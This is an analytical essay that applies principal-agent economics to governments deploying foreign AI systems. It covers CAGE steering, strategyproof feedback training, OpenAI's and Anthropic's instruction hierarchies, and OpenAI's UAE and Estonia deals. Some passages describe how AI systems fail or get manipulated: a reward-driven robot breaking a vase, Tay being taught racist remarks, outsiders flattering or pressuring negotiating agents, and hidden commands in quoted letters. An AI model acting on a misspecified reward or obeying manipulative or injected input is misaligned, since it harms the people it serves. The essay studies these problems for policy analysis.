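Even a vendor that is indifferent to risk may do the wrong work if the ministry can measure only part of what it wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The model supports the opponents. When an agent divides its attention among several tasks, a bonus for one draws attention away from the rest, and the best contract can be a fixed wage even if the principal has a good measure of one task. More generally,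 the harder it is to measure an agent's other work, the weaker the bonus on the measurable part should be.

A formula in *Incentives for Effort* shows how badly a reasonable-looking measure can fail. The ministry wants correct decisions but can verify only the number of frauds caught, so it pays for those. The vendor can do two things:

- Cleaning the data catches one more fraud and spares one honest claimant, for two more correct decisions per unit of work.
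- Tuning the model to flag more claims catches two more frauds and wrongly flags three honest claimants, for one fewer correct decision per unit of work.

If cleaning and tuning become harder at the same rate, the vendor puts twice as much work into tuning, because tuning earns it twice as much. One unit of cleaning and two of tuning catch five more frauds and wrongly flag five more honest people. The ministry's figures improve but the number of correct decisions doesn't change, so the best bonus in this case is zero.

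The ministry could instead fix the rate of flagging, so that the vendor can gain only by cleaning the data. The same bonus would then buy two correct decisions for every fraud caught. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that one can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and that restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure.

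They also recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. By that logic, a company that earns money by catching fraud shouldn't handle appeals from the people it has flagged.

The argument about who should own equipment also applies to retraining a model. Workers on piece rates may neglect machines they don't own, and a vendor paid per alert has a similar reason to neglect the upkeep of a model owned by the ministry. Owning the model would give the vendor a reason to maintain it, but the vendor would be protecting the model's value across all its customers, which might have little to do with how well the model handles one country's housing benefit.

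### Savings that the contract doesn't forbid

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 paper *The Proper Scope of Government* examines when a state should hire a private contractor to run a service, with prisons as the main case. In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which may harm quality. Neither side can write these ideas into the contract because nobody has thought of them yet.

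Suppose a contractor can save 10 by doing something that causes 15 worth of harm to the public. Because the contractor controls the prison or the software, it needs nobody's permission and keeps the whole 10. A public employee with the same idea would need the government's approval, and a government that counted the harm would refuse.

Suppose an improvement would cost 10 to develop and be worth 16 to the public. The contractor has to negotiate an extra payment for it. If the two sides split the 16 equally, the contractor would get only 8 after spending 10, so it doesn't develop the improvement. A public employee has even less reason to try, because the government can use the idea without its inventor and so doesn't have to pay half. As a result, the contractor cuts costs too eagerly and improves quality too little, while the employee does little of either.

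In the model, outsourcing is therefore better when new ideas matter a lot and the contract or competition can control harmful cost-cutting. There are plenty of new ideas in AI, which is a good argument for buying from a company, but the second condition is harder to meet.

In the first section's fraud screen, a system that clears everybody would satisfy a contract requiring 95 percent of decisions to be correct. Only 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, so that system would be right 98 percent of the time. The threshold that suits the ministry best would breach the contract, because it flags so many honest people that only 91 percent of decisions are correct. Overall accuracy also reveals little about small groups. A vendor could save money by not testing how the model treats people with two addresses, with little effect on overall accuracy.

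A vendor can save money even more easily on appeals. A contract may require it to answer every appeal within thirty days, and it can comply by sending an automatic letter that restates the score, which costs far less than having a person reopen the file. If claimants give up after the letter, mistakes in their cases aren't counted as errors, so a worse appeals process can make the system look more accurate.

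If the law on benefits changes, a model trained on older claims will gradually make more mistakes. The vendor saves money by postponing retraining, and a contractual duty to "maintain the system" may only require it to keep the servers running. In that case, the ministry has to pay extra for retraining, and if the model is closed, it can't hire a competitor to do it for less.

In all three cases, the comparison with a public employee assumes that the government takes harm to the public into account. A ministry that cares mainly about its budget might approve all these savings, and running the system in-house would then protect nobody. CORE Econ's *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents* describes voters as principals who have no binding contract that makes their elected agents follow their wishes. A claimant therefore depends on two incomplete agreements, one between citizens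 and their government and one between the government and the vendor.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

The software has a similar gap. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, which scores behaviour so that training can make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a 2018 paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract, because the designer writes down only part of what they want and the system pursues that part.

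Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, knowing that the employer would object, other people would disapprove, and a court might make somebody pay for the damage. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms, and people anticipate this when they decide what to do. Since no one will ever write a complete reward function, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on the same outside rules.

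*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A complete contract would have to specify the right action and reward for every possible input and output. According to the paper, no developer can do this, because there are too many situations to list and because human values are hard to translate into a score even for the situations a developer could list.

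A language model can often supply a missing term that the box-carrying robot could not, such as avoiding the vase, because its training text contains many examples of people doing so. But enforcement works differently for a model than for a worker. A court can fine the vendor or overrule the ministry, but neither changes the model unless somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions.

### Whose courts and whose norms?

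When the vendor is domestic, the country's legal system usually fills the gaps in its contract with the state, and the model is more likely to have been trained on the norms of the people it affects. When the vendor is foreign, what fills a gap depends on which gap it is.

For the contract itself, the parties normally choose a governing law and a court or arbitrator, and a vendor with a standard contract will tend to propose its own. The choice can matter a good deal. English law generally requires a supplier of services to use reasonable care and skill but, unlike the German civil code, imposes no general duty to perform contracts in good faith. If the contract doesn't mention retraining, the vendor might therefore owe more under one law than under the other. In either country, the court will mainly consider what the ministry and the vendor agreed, and the claimants had no part in that agreement.

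Claimants have to rely on the host state's public law instead. Its courts can order the ministry to reconsider a decision, but a foreign vendor has to help carry out that order only as far as its contract requires. An order to produce the model's records may also conflict with the law of the vendor's home state. Local courts can also fill gaps badly, as English courts did when they presumed that the Post Office's Horizon software was working properly and convicted people who ran Post Office branches.

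When instructions don't cover a case, the developer has usually shaped how the model will handle it long before any dispute. Suppose a ministry instructs a foreign chatbot to explain a benefit for people who "live alone", and a woman asks whether she still qualifies now that her nephew sleeps in the spare room during term time. The host country may treat him as a guest, while most of the model's training text comes from places that would count him as a household member. The ministry can correct this with one sentence in the system prompt if it has anticipated the case. Otherwise the chatbot will probably apply the foreign norm, and the woman may never make a claim that a court could examine.

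## Does an AI system behave like the agent in these models?

In the economic models, the agent is whoever responds to the principals' rewards. When a vendor runs a state's technology, the agent may be the vendor, with the AI system as its tool. Or the agent may be the system itself, which the vendor, the ministry and the users shape directly through training, instructions and requests.

A rough test for choosing between these readings is what it would take to change an output. If someone at the vendor would have to decide on the change, the vendor is the agent. If a new instruction or reward signal would change the output without that decision, it is useful to treat the system as the agent. Korinek and Balwit's definition allows this because it makes no claim about minds.

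### Which reading fits which system

A fixed classifier, such as the fraud screen, fits the reading in which the vendor is the agent. *Delegated Classification* (2023) treats the firm that trains a classifier as the agent and the classifier as its product. The client can't see the training data, so it faces the hidden-action problem and has to pay according to results. After training, the same claim gets the same score whatever incentives anyone offers. The parties can still try to change the threshold, but they have to go through the people who set it.

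Both readings apply to a hosted language model, because different choices are made in different places. The vendor decides which model answers, how much computing it uses and how to bill for it. Vendors usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and customers can't check the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives an example in which a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, but the vendor could report the word as four and charge for four. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, because customers can count characters.

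*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds that payment per token rewards long-winded answers and needless computation, and that a provider can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. In the paper's formal model, the customer pays a share of the output's value, and the provider's best choice of AI model switches at a particular share. The provider keeps whatever it saves, so it is the agent for these choices.

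Nobody at the vendor chooses the words of a particular reply, and a ministry can change them by rewriting the system prompt. Treating the AI system itself as the agent therefore works better here. The vendor is then one of several principals, and its influence comes from training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which the model's earlier alignment could override what its immediate user preferred.

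The system reading best fits an autonomous agent, meaning software that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected how outsiders can manipulate an agent that deals with them on someone else's behalf. A vendor negotiating with a procurement agent, for example, can flatter it, press it or invent a deadline to extract information or concessions. An agent with several legitimate users also has to arbitrate among them. The interfaces evaluated in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) label each message with its sender but put all messages into a single "user" role. Messages from a caseworker and a claimant would then reach the model in the same role.

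The vendor can replace the model even when the AI system acts autonomously, so it is always partly correct to treat the vendor as the agent. The distinction matters because an instruction changes the software's output but not the vendor's incentives, while a penalty clause does the reverse.

### A language model as a common agent

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) literally treats a language model as the common agent of several principals. The principals are objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper's method, CAGE, steers a trained model while it generates text, without retraining it.

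At each step, the language model assigns a probability to each candidate token. These probabilities are its base policy. A separate scoring model for each objective rates the candidates, and the user gives each objective a weight. Each objective may then add an incentive to any candidate, from zero up to the objective's weight times the candidate's score. CAGE adds up the incentives and shifts probability towards the candidates with the highest totals.

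A number called τ sets how strongly the model stays near its base policy. If candidate *a* has base probability p₀(*a*) and total incentive Y(*a*), its new probability is

p(*a*) = p₀(*a*) × exp(Y(*a*)/τ) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidates.

This is the model's best response, in the sense that it maximises the expected incentive minus τ times the distance from the base policy. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.)

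Suppose the candidates are two whole answers to a political question, and the base policy gives a neutral answer 80 percent of the time and an official line 20 percent. Somebody then adds an incentive of 1 to the official line. If τ is 1, this multiplies the official line's 0.2 by about 2.72, which makes 0.54, while the neutral answer keeps its 0.8. The official line's share is now 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.8), or about 40 percent. If τ is 0.5, the same incentive raises it to about 65 percent.

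In CAGE, an objective normally offers less than the full value an answer has for it. Its payoff from an answer is its weighted score minus the incentive it contributes, so its payoff is higher if another objective contributes instead. Suppose the official line is worth 6 in total, the neutral answer is worth nothing, and τ is 1. Solving the game for one, two and three equal objectives gives the following results.

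| Objectives | Worth to each | Incentive from each | Total incentive | Chance of official line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 55% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 40% |

The objectives in this example all agree, but splitting the same value among more of them leaves the model closer to where it started. If the full value of 6 went into the incentive, the official line would appear 99 percent of the time. Separate principals have the same weakness in Bernheim and Whinston's model of hidden action.

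Chen and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the game has only one equilibrium policy and only one total incentive that produces it. A menu auction, by contrast, can end up in any of several equilibria, some of them wasteful. A single predictable outcome would be an advantage for a public system.

Their Theorem 3 shows that the equilibrium maximises the user's weighted score minus two penalties, each multiplied by the number of objectives. The first is τ times the distance from the base policy. The second grows when any candidate's probability falls far below its base level, which keeps the model from dropping unpopular answers altogether.

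The multiplier on the first cost appears to be wrong. The proof drops a term as constant, but that term changes with the model's probabilities. The theorem's expression puts the official line at 45 percent for two objectives and 30 percent for three, while solving the game directly gives 55 and 40 percent. The multiplier on the second cost is correct and is enough to produce the pattern in the table.

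In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, on 1,000 test prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness and measured the range of trade-offs each method could reach. CAGE scored 261 on this measure, against 103 to 114 for three existing methods. On a measure of how well the answers matched the chosen weights, CAGE scored 0.80, against 0.51 for the next-best method. They also used the same scoring models to steer a version about nine times larger, where CAGE scored 356, against 262 for the next-best method.

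With humour as a third objective and a different base model, the lead in range shrank to almost nothing (7.26 against 7.17). The match to the weights improved from 0.68 to 0.72. The gains came mainly where helpfulness was part of the trade-off.

These results show that the method can steer a model between two objectives. They are weaker evidence of whether people would prefer the answers, because in the main experiment Chen and colleagues used the same two scoring models to assign the initial rewards and to grade the final answers.

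### The advantage of training the base model

Because the formula multiplies base probabilities, whoever trained the base model starts with an advantage. With τ at 1, an incentive of 1.4 brings an answer from 20 percent to an even chance against the alternative. An answer that starts at 1 percent needs 4.6, and one that starts at 0.1 percent needs 6.9. No incentive can raise an answer whose base probability is zero. In its main experiments, CAGE also considers only the top 50 candidate tokens at each step, so a token outside that list can't be chosen.

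The size of the vendor's advantage depends on τ, so it matters who sets τ. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. At that value, an incentive of 1 would raise the probability of the official line from 20 percent to more than 99.9 percent, and the vendor's advantage would hardly matter. A ministry that controls the final stage of steering and can choose a low τ may therefore get most of what it wants from a foreign model, provided the model already produces it sometimes.

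Methods other than CAGE can produce the same head start. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train models on human ratings. In the standard method, annotators choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards high rewards while penalising distance from the base model. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer is proportional to its base probability times an exponential of its reward, the same form as in CAGE. Later tuning by a host state would therefore also start from the vendor's probabilities. Halpern and colleagues warn that if the push towards reward is strong, a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability, so small errors in combining people's judgments can become large errors in the answers.

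### When the principals are real rivals

CAGE's principals are objectives weighted by one user, not rival parties. The incentives exist only in a calculation, with no actual payments, and the scoring models have no interests of their own to misreport. To apply CAGE to a state chatbot, somebody would have to build a scoring model for each of the vendor, the ministry and the citizens, then decide how much weight each gets. A party with zero weight can add no incentive. CAGE can show what follows from a set of weights, but it doesn't model the struggle over who sets them.

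*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes an auction in which rival advertisers pay to influence one chatbot's reply. In its example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and the reply mentions both a company that sells lessons and one that sells instruments. The auction, MOSAIC, generates a set of candidate replies, adds up what each is worth to the advertisers, and picks one at random, with probabilities that approach those given by the formula above as the number of candidates grows. It sets the payments so that each advertiser does best by reporting its true values, whatever the others do.

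The user doesn't bid in the auction and is protected only because replies are kept close to a reference model, which is assumed to be useful. Citizens would be in the same position if a vendor and a ministry bid to influence a public chatbot's replies, and their protection would be only as good as the reference model. If that model had learned a foreign norm about who counts as a household member, keeping replies close to it would preserve the error.

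MOSAIC's reference model hardly ever mentions brands, so most of its candidates are worth little to advertisers. Soumalias and colleagues therefore generate the candidates with a second model that is given the advertisers' descriptions of themselves, and they correct for this when choosing among them. The correction becomes exact only as the number of candidates grows toward infinity. With few candidates, whoever writes the list has some influence over the result, as does the operator in the flagging example who never mentions the middle rule.

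### Learning from several people's behaviour

Often nobody can write down what a party wants as a score, so the system has to infer it from what people do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people without knowing their preferences. The people act first, and the robot infers from their actions what each one values. It then acts to maximise some combination of their interests, such as the sum.

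A person who is a robot's only teacher gains by teaching it well, but when several people teach it, each gains by pulling it towards their own preferences. Suppose a scheduling system sets appointment lengths by averaging what two benefit offices do. One office prefers 20 minutes and the other 30, so if both run the appointments they prefer, the average is 25. If the second office starts running 40-minute appointments, the average rises to 30, which is what it wanted. The first office has the same reason to exaggerate in the other direction, and each office's best choice depends on what the other does.

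A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows how hard it is to design this problem away. A method for making a group decision is straightforward if each person has a best way to behave regardless of what the others do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that, if people may have any preferences at all, a straightforward method without chance must either give one person the decision or limit the outcome to two options. In 1978 he extended the result to methods that use chance, showing that the straightforward ones are lotteries over rules with only two possible outcomes and rules in which one person chooses from a fixed set of options. The theorem applies to learning from behaviour because a demonstration works like a vote.

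Fickinger and colleagues used a small simulated grid, with two people and a robot running a common learning method, to test whether working out a profitable lie would be too difficult in practice. Honest behaviour was best when the two people wanted similar things, but when they wanted different things, the solver found that one of them should take a route that person would never have chosen alone. A second paper, subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can find such a route quickly.

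They compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the messages it received. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending extreme messages, which is the same tactic as running a 40-minute appointment.

### Making honesty worth it

The second paper gets around Gibbard's theorem by having the system learn from behaviour that matters to the people themselves. If the second office must actually run 40-minute appointments to influence a future schedule, it loses time every day. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial when people get enough of their reward from their own actions.

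The parameter β measures how much a person cares about the direct results of a demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, honesty is everyone's best strategy whenever β is greater than M. For a single decision, this is because choosing anything but your favourite action loses you at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, while the most you could gain from the robot is M.

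When rewards can take any value, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between any person's best and second-best options, which can be enormous. A smaller β still helps. With three voters, three options and a simple vote for one's favourite, a voter has reason to behave strategically under a third of possible preferences when β is 0, but only a ninth when β is 1.

The condition fits workplaces better than benefit claims. Caseworkers' ordinary decisions affect their own working day, so a system that learns from those decisions should get fairly reliable evidence of how caseworkers like to work, though it would learn less about what claimants want. For a claimant, the system's decision about the rent money matters far more than filling in the form in the most convenient way. β is therefore low in this model, and the claimant has a strong incentive to behave in whatever way produces the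 payment.

An AI system can also miss a good compromise even when people behave honestly. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options, which one person values at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. They propose rewarding each person for an action only the first time, so that people go on to reveal their second and third choices.

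The same trade-offs arise when people rate answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one rater who exaggerates can make an existing training method produce almost arbitrarily bad outcomes. It also proves that with *k* raters, any method that removes all reason to misreport can deliver only 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare in the worst case. The paper proposes a compromise that uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. If three offices prefer 20, 25 and 30 minutes, the median is 25, and it stays 25 if the last office pretends to want 40. This method only approximately removes the incentive to lie, and it needs extra assumptions about which outcomes the system can reach.

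According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), under any method that is fully proof against lying, each person in effect faces a menu of possible system behaviours. The menu depends only on what the others report, and the person gets the item on it that they like best. One such method takes a separate vote on every choice between two responses. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a vote records only which side a person is on. But if two people would gain 1 from flagging a claim and a third would lose 10, the system flags it by two votes to one.

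### Citizens who never use the system

All these methods need some evidence of what people want. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) borrows the term "indirect stakeholders" from design research for people who are affected by a system but never interact with it. Examples include a pedestrian on a street with smart cameras and a claimant whose file is scored by a fraud screen. These people can't demonstrate what they want to the system, and they don't rate its answers.

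Other people's ratings are a poor substitute. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from a small group of annotators to a much larger population. They also show that, in an idealised case, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most annotators find acceptable. If the annotators live in another country, their broad agreement is weak evidence of whether a nephew in the spare room counts as a household member in this one.

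A government could survey citizens directly. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting rule in which groups of stakeholders state preferences over its outputs. It doesn't count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder, even though that company has the most influence over the result. Surveys also lack the collegial mechanism's protection, because respondents lose nothing by giving a false answer. β is therefore zero, and an organised group could exaggerate freely. Most individuals probably have little temptation to exaggerate, since one answer among thousands changes very little.

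An AI system could also infer people's preferences from their surroundings, which they have already shaped to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it, so a robot should too. The algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to infer side effects to avoid and preferences about how to organise a space, in a set of simple simulated environments.

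People's surroundings can be evidence of what they prefer even if they never interact with the system, and this evidence is hard to fake because people have to live in the surroundings they arrange. But surroundings also reflect what people could afford and what others allowed them to do. If few people in a district claim a benefit, the rest may not need it, or the form may be too hard to complete. A resident who takes a longer route home to avoid cameras would look in the data like someone who prefers the longer route.

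## Who sets the rules for a national version of a foreign chatbot?

When a ministry deploys a foreign chatbot, the developer has already decided whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, publish these rankings, so anyone can look up where a government customer ranks. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents specify.

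### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI's ranking is in its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. In the version that OpenAI (2025) issued in October 2025, instructions have five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. Root rules are fixed. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override them within a conversation.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user.
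3. Developer instructions come from whoever builds a service on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults, such as tone, that can give way to hints in the conversation.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mostly concern teenagers and the handling of false premises, and neither entry mentions a change to this order.

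A government that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models is a developer. Its instructions take priority over those of the citizens who use the chatbot, and OpenAI's take priority over both. OpenAI may also give the chatbot instructions, through system messages, that the government doesn't know about.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That reasoning suits a recipe app much better than a benefits office, because a claimant who dislikes the ministry's chatbot can't take her claim to another ministry.

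People who never use the chatbot have no rank. If a caseworker pastes in a claimant's letter as a quotation, the model should treat any request in it as information, not as an instruction. This is a sensible defence against hidden commands, but it means that only the root rules on third parties protect the claimant. Under those rules, the model shouldn't disclose private information or discriminate on protected traits when it helps with a decision. When it acts on its own, it should keep disruption to non-users small. It may object to an instruction, but it shouldn't report the ministry to anyone, because OpenAI doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality.

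Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, the constitution lists three types of principals whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. A ministry would be an operator, so it could narrow what Claude does but couldn't turn it against its users. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain why. It should also be honest and considerate towards people who aren't principals, and refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

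This last rule could protect citizens who never use the system, but it relies on the model to judge what is legitimate. OpenAI avoids asking its models for that kind of judgement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions very broadly. A host state will probably find OpenAI's approach more predictable, but Anthropic's may better protect a citizen whose government gives the bad instruction, provided the model recognises the problem. However, Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a government with a specialised model may be working under different rules.

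If a developer instead ranked human control above everything else, its models would always accept correction or shutdown. The people in control would presumably include ministry officials but not claimants, so the rule would protect claimants only as far as those officials cared about them.

### What OpenAI promises about localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains what may change when the company adapts a model to a country. It starts from the premise that few countries can build the most capable models themselves and that governments want more than a translation. Some of its promises cover every deployment, while others cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The table also includes a promise, on system messages, from the company's March explanation of the Model Spec.

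| Promise | Every deployment | OpenAI's own consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| No severe harms, including violence, persecution and mass surveillance | Yes | Yes |
| No targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, and no eroding of civic participation | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards for people's privacy when they use AI | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Encouraged | Yes |
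| Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | Encouraged | Yes |
| Notice in each reply of content omitted or added for legal reasons | Unclear | Yes |
| No system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity | No promise | Yes |

"Encouraged" means that OpenAI would like outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the principle but doesn't require them to, though its usage policies still apply. A government can be in either group.

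The promise about the balance of facts matters most for a national version, but OpenAI describes objectivity as a default that an explicit instruction can override, and developers may steer a model's point of view within safety limits. A ministry that builds its own chatbot could therefore tell it to present the government's position as correct. A root rule forbids political content designed to manipulate particular people or groups but allows content for a broad audience, so giving everyone the same official line would seem to be allowed. The general ban on large-scale manipulation might still apply, but someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the content was public information or manipulation.

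ChatGPT's rules also leave a gap, because the October 2025 Model Spec bars localisation from overriding any rule above the guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a state makes it illegal to criticise its ruler, ChatGPT may leave the criticism out. The user would learn what type of content was missing and why, but the omission would still change the balance of facts.

The table marks the notice rule as unclear because OpenAI's documents don't quite match. The February policy lists notice among the promises for consumer products. The Model Spec makes notice a system rule for local deployments in general, and only OpenAI could lift that rule.

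On either reading, the notice rule covers only what the law requires. If a ministry prefers its chatbot to avoid a subject, it can put that in the developer's instructions. The model shouldn't follow such an instruction in a way that misleads the user, but OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the developer has marked as confidential. A government that wants a chatbot to avoid a subject may therefore attract less notice by writing a confidential instruction than by passing a law.

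### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was building a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. People familiar with the matter said it would suit the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the UAE government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source, and the parties were still settling the details.

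OpenAI would still offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE, but would adjust it where Emirati law prohibits content and show users a message saying so. The government's version would be OpenAI's existing model with further tuning, so users might still coax out answers the tuning was meant to suppress.

If officials are the only users, only they would see the chatbot's notices. Suppose an official asks it to summarise a year of complaints about migrant workers' housing, and it leaves out those that blame the government. Any warning would appear on the official's screen, while the workers would see only the resulting policy.

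The UAE is tied to OpenAI as an investor as well as a customer. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. This was a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders, not to OpenAI. But Albergotti also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion and that Abu Dhabi might again be crucial.

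Bernheim and Whinston would count such money as a payment if the UAE tied it to how the chatbot behaves. Albergotti reports no such link. But a company that hopes to raise money from a government has a reason to accommodate it without being asked, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary customer service.

The partnership has since grown considerably. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes four agreements signed on 2 November 2026. In one project, officials use OpenAI's models to help check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, which the emirate is converting into a form AI systems can read. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The models run in data centres inside the UAE, through OpenAI's local service. A separate five-year agreement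 with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

Abu Dhabi describes all this as a step towards the first "AI-native" government. So far there is only one pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that a senior official told The National the partnership began early in 2026. Semafor's story appeared at about that time, and it is unclear whether the chatbot it described ever went into use.

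In the permit project, if a regulation requires "adequate" refrigeration, someone has to decide what the machine-readable version will accept as adequate. An importer whose shipment is rejected would want to know whether the ministry or the vendor's engineers made that decision.

### Estonia and the terms of OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI is also testing a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This case is much easier to defend because Estonia publishes its curriculum, so teachers and parents can compare the chatbot's answers with it, and voters can replace the government that approved it.

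But even a school version changes more than tone. Estonian history lessons treat the Soviet takeover of 1940 as an occupation, while Russian officials have long maintained that Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily. Estonia's account is accurate, so a model can follow the curriculum and stay objective. In another country, following the curriculum might conflict with staying objective.

The Estonian students may also have weaker guarantees than other ChatGPT users. Their pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions, so it seems to count as an organisational subscription. OpenAI encourages the administrators of these subscriptions to keep the promises it makes to consumers, but doesn't require them to.

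Both projects belong to OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) announced the programme in May 2025, offering governments help with building data centres, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a national start-up fund. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, and therefore in what the company called "continued US-led AI leadership". The UAE was the first to sign. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, Emirati investment in American infrastructure and nationwide access to ChatGPT.

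The vendor's home state is involved throughout. OpenAI developed the Emirati deal "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported that the company would work with Washington, which controls exports, to decide where its technology can go. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI says that nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks of each new model before deployment because some may be unsuitable for certain locations. A country that hosts a data centre can keep its data at home, but under these terms hosting doesn't give it control of the model.

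OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it says includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. If the UAE gets a chatbot that repeats its monarchy's political line, that would be hard to reconcile with that aim. OpenAI could reply that its red lines still apply, but they don't require a government's own chatbot to be objective.

### Self-government or a borrowed voice?

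One argument for local adaptation is that the global version isn't neutral either. A model that counts a visiting nephew as a household member applies a foreign norm that the host country never voted for. Countries also set different limits on speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for example, while the United States generally protects it, and few people would want an American company to settle the matter for Germans. A vendor that refused all local changes would impose its own rules and those of its home state on everyone else.

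Citizens might not benefit much if OpenAI refused, because the UAE's government could instead add the political line it wants to one of the Arabic models the country has spent years developing. OpenAI at least has published limits and a reputation to lose.

People trust a familiar chatbot partly because they don't think of it as the government's, so a ruler who puts an official line into it gains credibility that the vendor earned elsewhere. Readers of a state newspaper know who controls it and can discount what it prints. They get much less warning that a political answer is the official line when it comes from a chatbot that helps with their homework and tax forms. The answers are also private, so nobody else can see them and object.

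The argument from self-government depends on how strong the government's claim to speak for its people is. It is strong for a speech law that a parliament passed in public and courts can strike down, but weak for a political line that an unelected ruler privately asks a contractor to add. OpenAI's policy doesn't distinguish between these cases, because its test is whether the law requires a change, and an absolute ruler can make law just as an elected parliament can.

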